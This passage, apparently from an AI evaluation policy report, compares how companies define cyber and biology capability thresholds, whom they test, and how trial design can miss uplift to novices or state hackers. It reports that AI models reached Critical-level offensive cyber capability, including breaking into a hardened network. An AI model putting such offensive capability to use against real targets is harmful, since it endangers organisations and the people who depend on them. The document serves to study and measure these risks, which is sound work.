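OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by the target and how much the AI does alone. A model can reach the higher threshold, Critical, by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, then an upcoming model. It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower level, High. AISI believes its December results support OpenAI's later judgment that both Astra models are Critical.

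A comparison by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, shows that other companies do specify attackers. The table adds the comparison that each threshold seems to require.

| Threshold | Whom to test | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices with basic technical training | Their success with AI and with 2021 tools |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical, help for experts | Experts | Their success with and without AI |
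| OpenAI, biology, Critical, full automation | Nobody | Whether AI with equipment can do the whole job |
| Amazon, cyber | Moderately skilled attackers | Their success with AI and with other public tools |
| Microsoft, cyber, High | Attackers of low to medium skill | Their success with and without AI |
| Microsoft, cyber, Critical | Low-skilled attackers, or well-resourced experts | Their success with and without AI |
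| OpenAI, cyber, Critical, new attacks | Skilled attackers | How long they and the AI take on the same target |

The last row includes people, although OpenAI's definition does not, because "hardened" is a matter of judgment. Irregular concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, while AISI found that it could break into a network that AISI had hardened. The two probably used different standards, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies have not agreed on what counts as good protection. Most people would accept that a network was hardened if skilled attackers needed months to get in, whereas an AI's success would be less alarming if those attackers could do it over a weekend.

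Small trials have a serious weakness for thresholds about novices, because they can miss a tiny improvement that matters when it reaches many people. Suppose 50,000 people want to break into companies, and AI raises the share who can from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. That would add 50 capable attackers, but a trial as large as the one in biology would most likely record no successes in either group.

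Attacks by people with ordinary skills and tools are already increasing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models. Their tools give them no ability that a typical attacker lacks, but make their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A test of whether the best model can defeat a hardened network would not have measured this effect.

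State programmes are the hardest group to account for. The Frontier Model Forum observes that companies' policies generally do not address highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although these attackers may do the most harm. They may also gain less from AI at first, because they already have the expertise. Neither the novice trial nor a test in which an AI attacks a network alone can measure how much they would gain. Measuring that would require experienced teams to attack well-defended networks with and without AI, over weeks or months. AI companies can hardly recruit another country's hackers for this, but a government could run the test with its own hackers.
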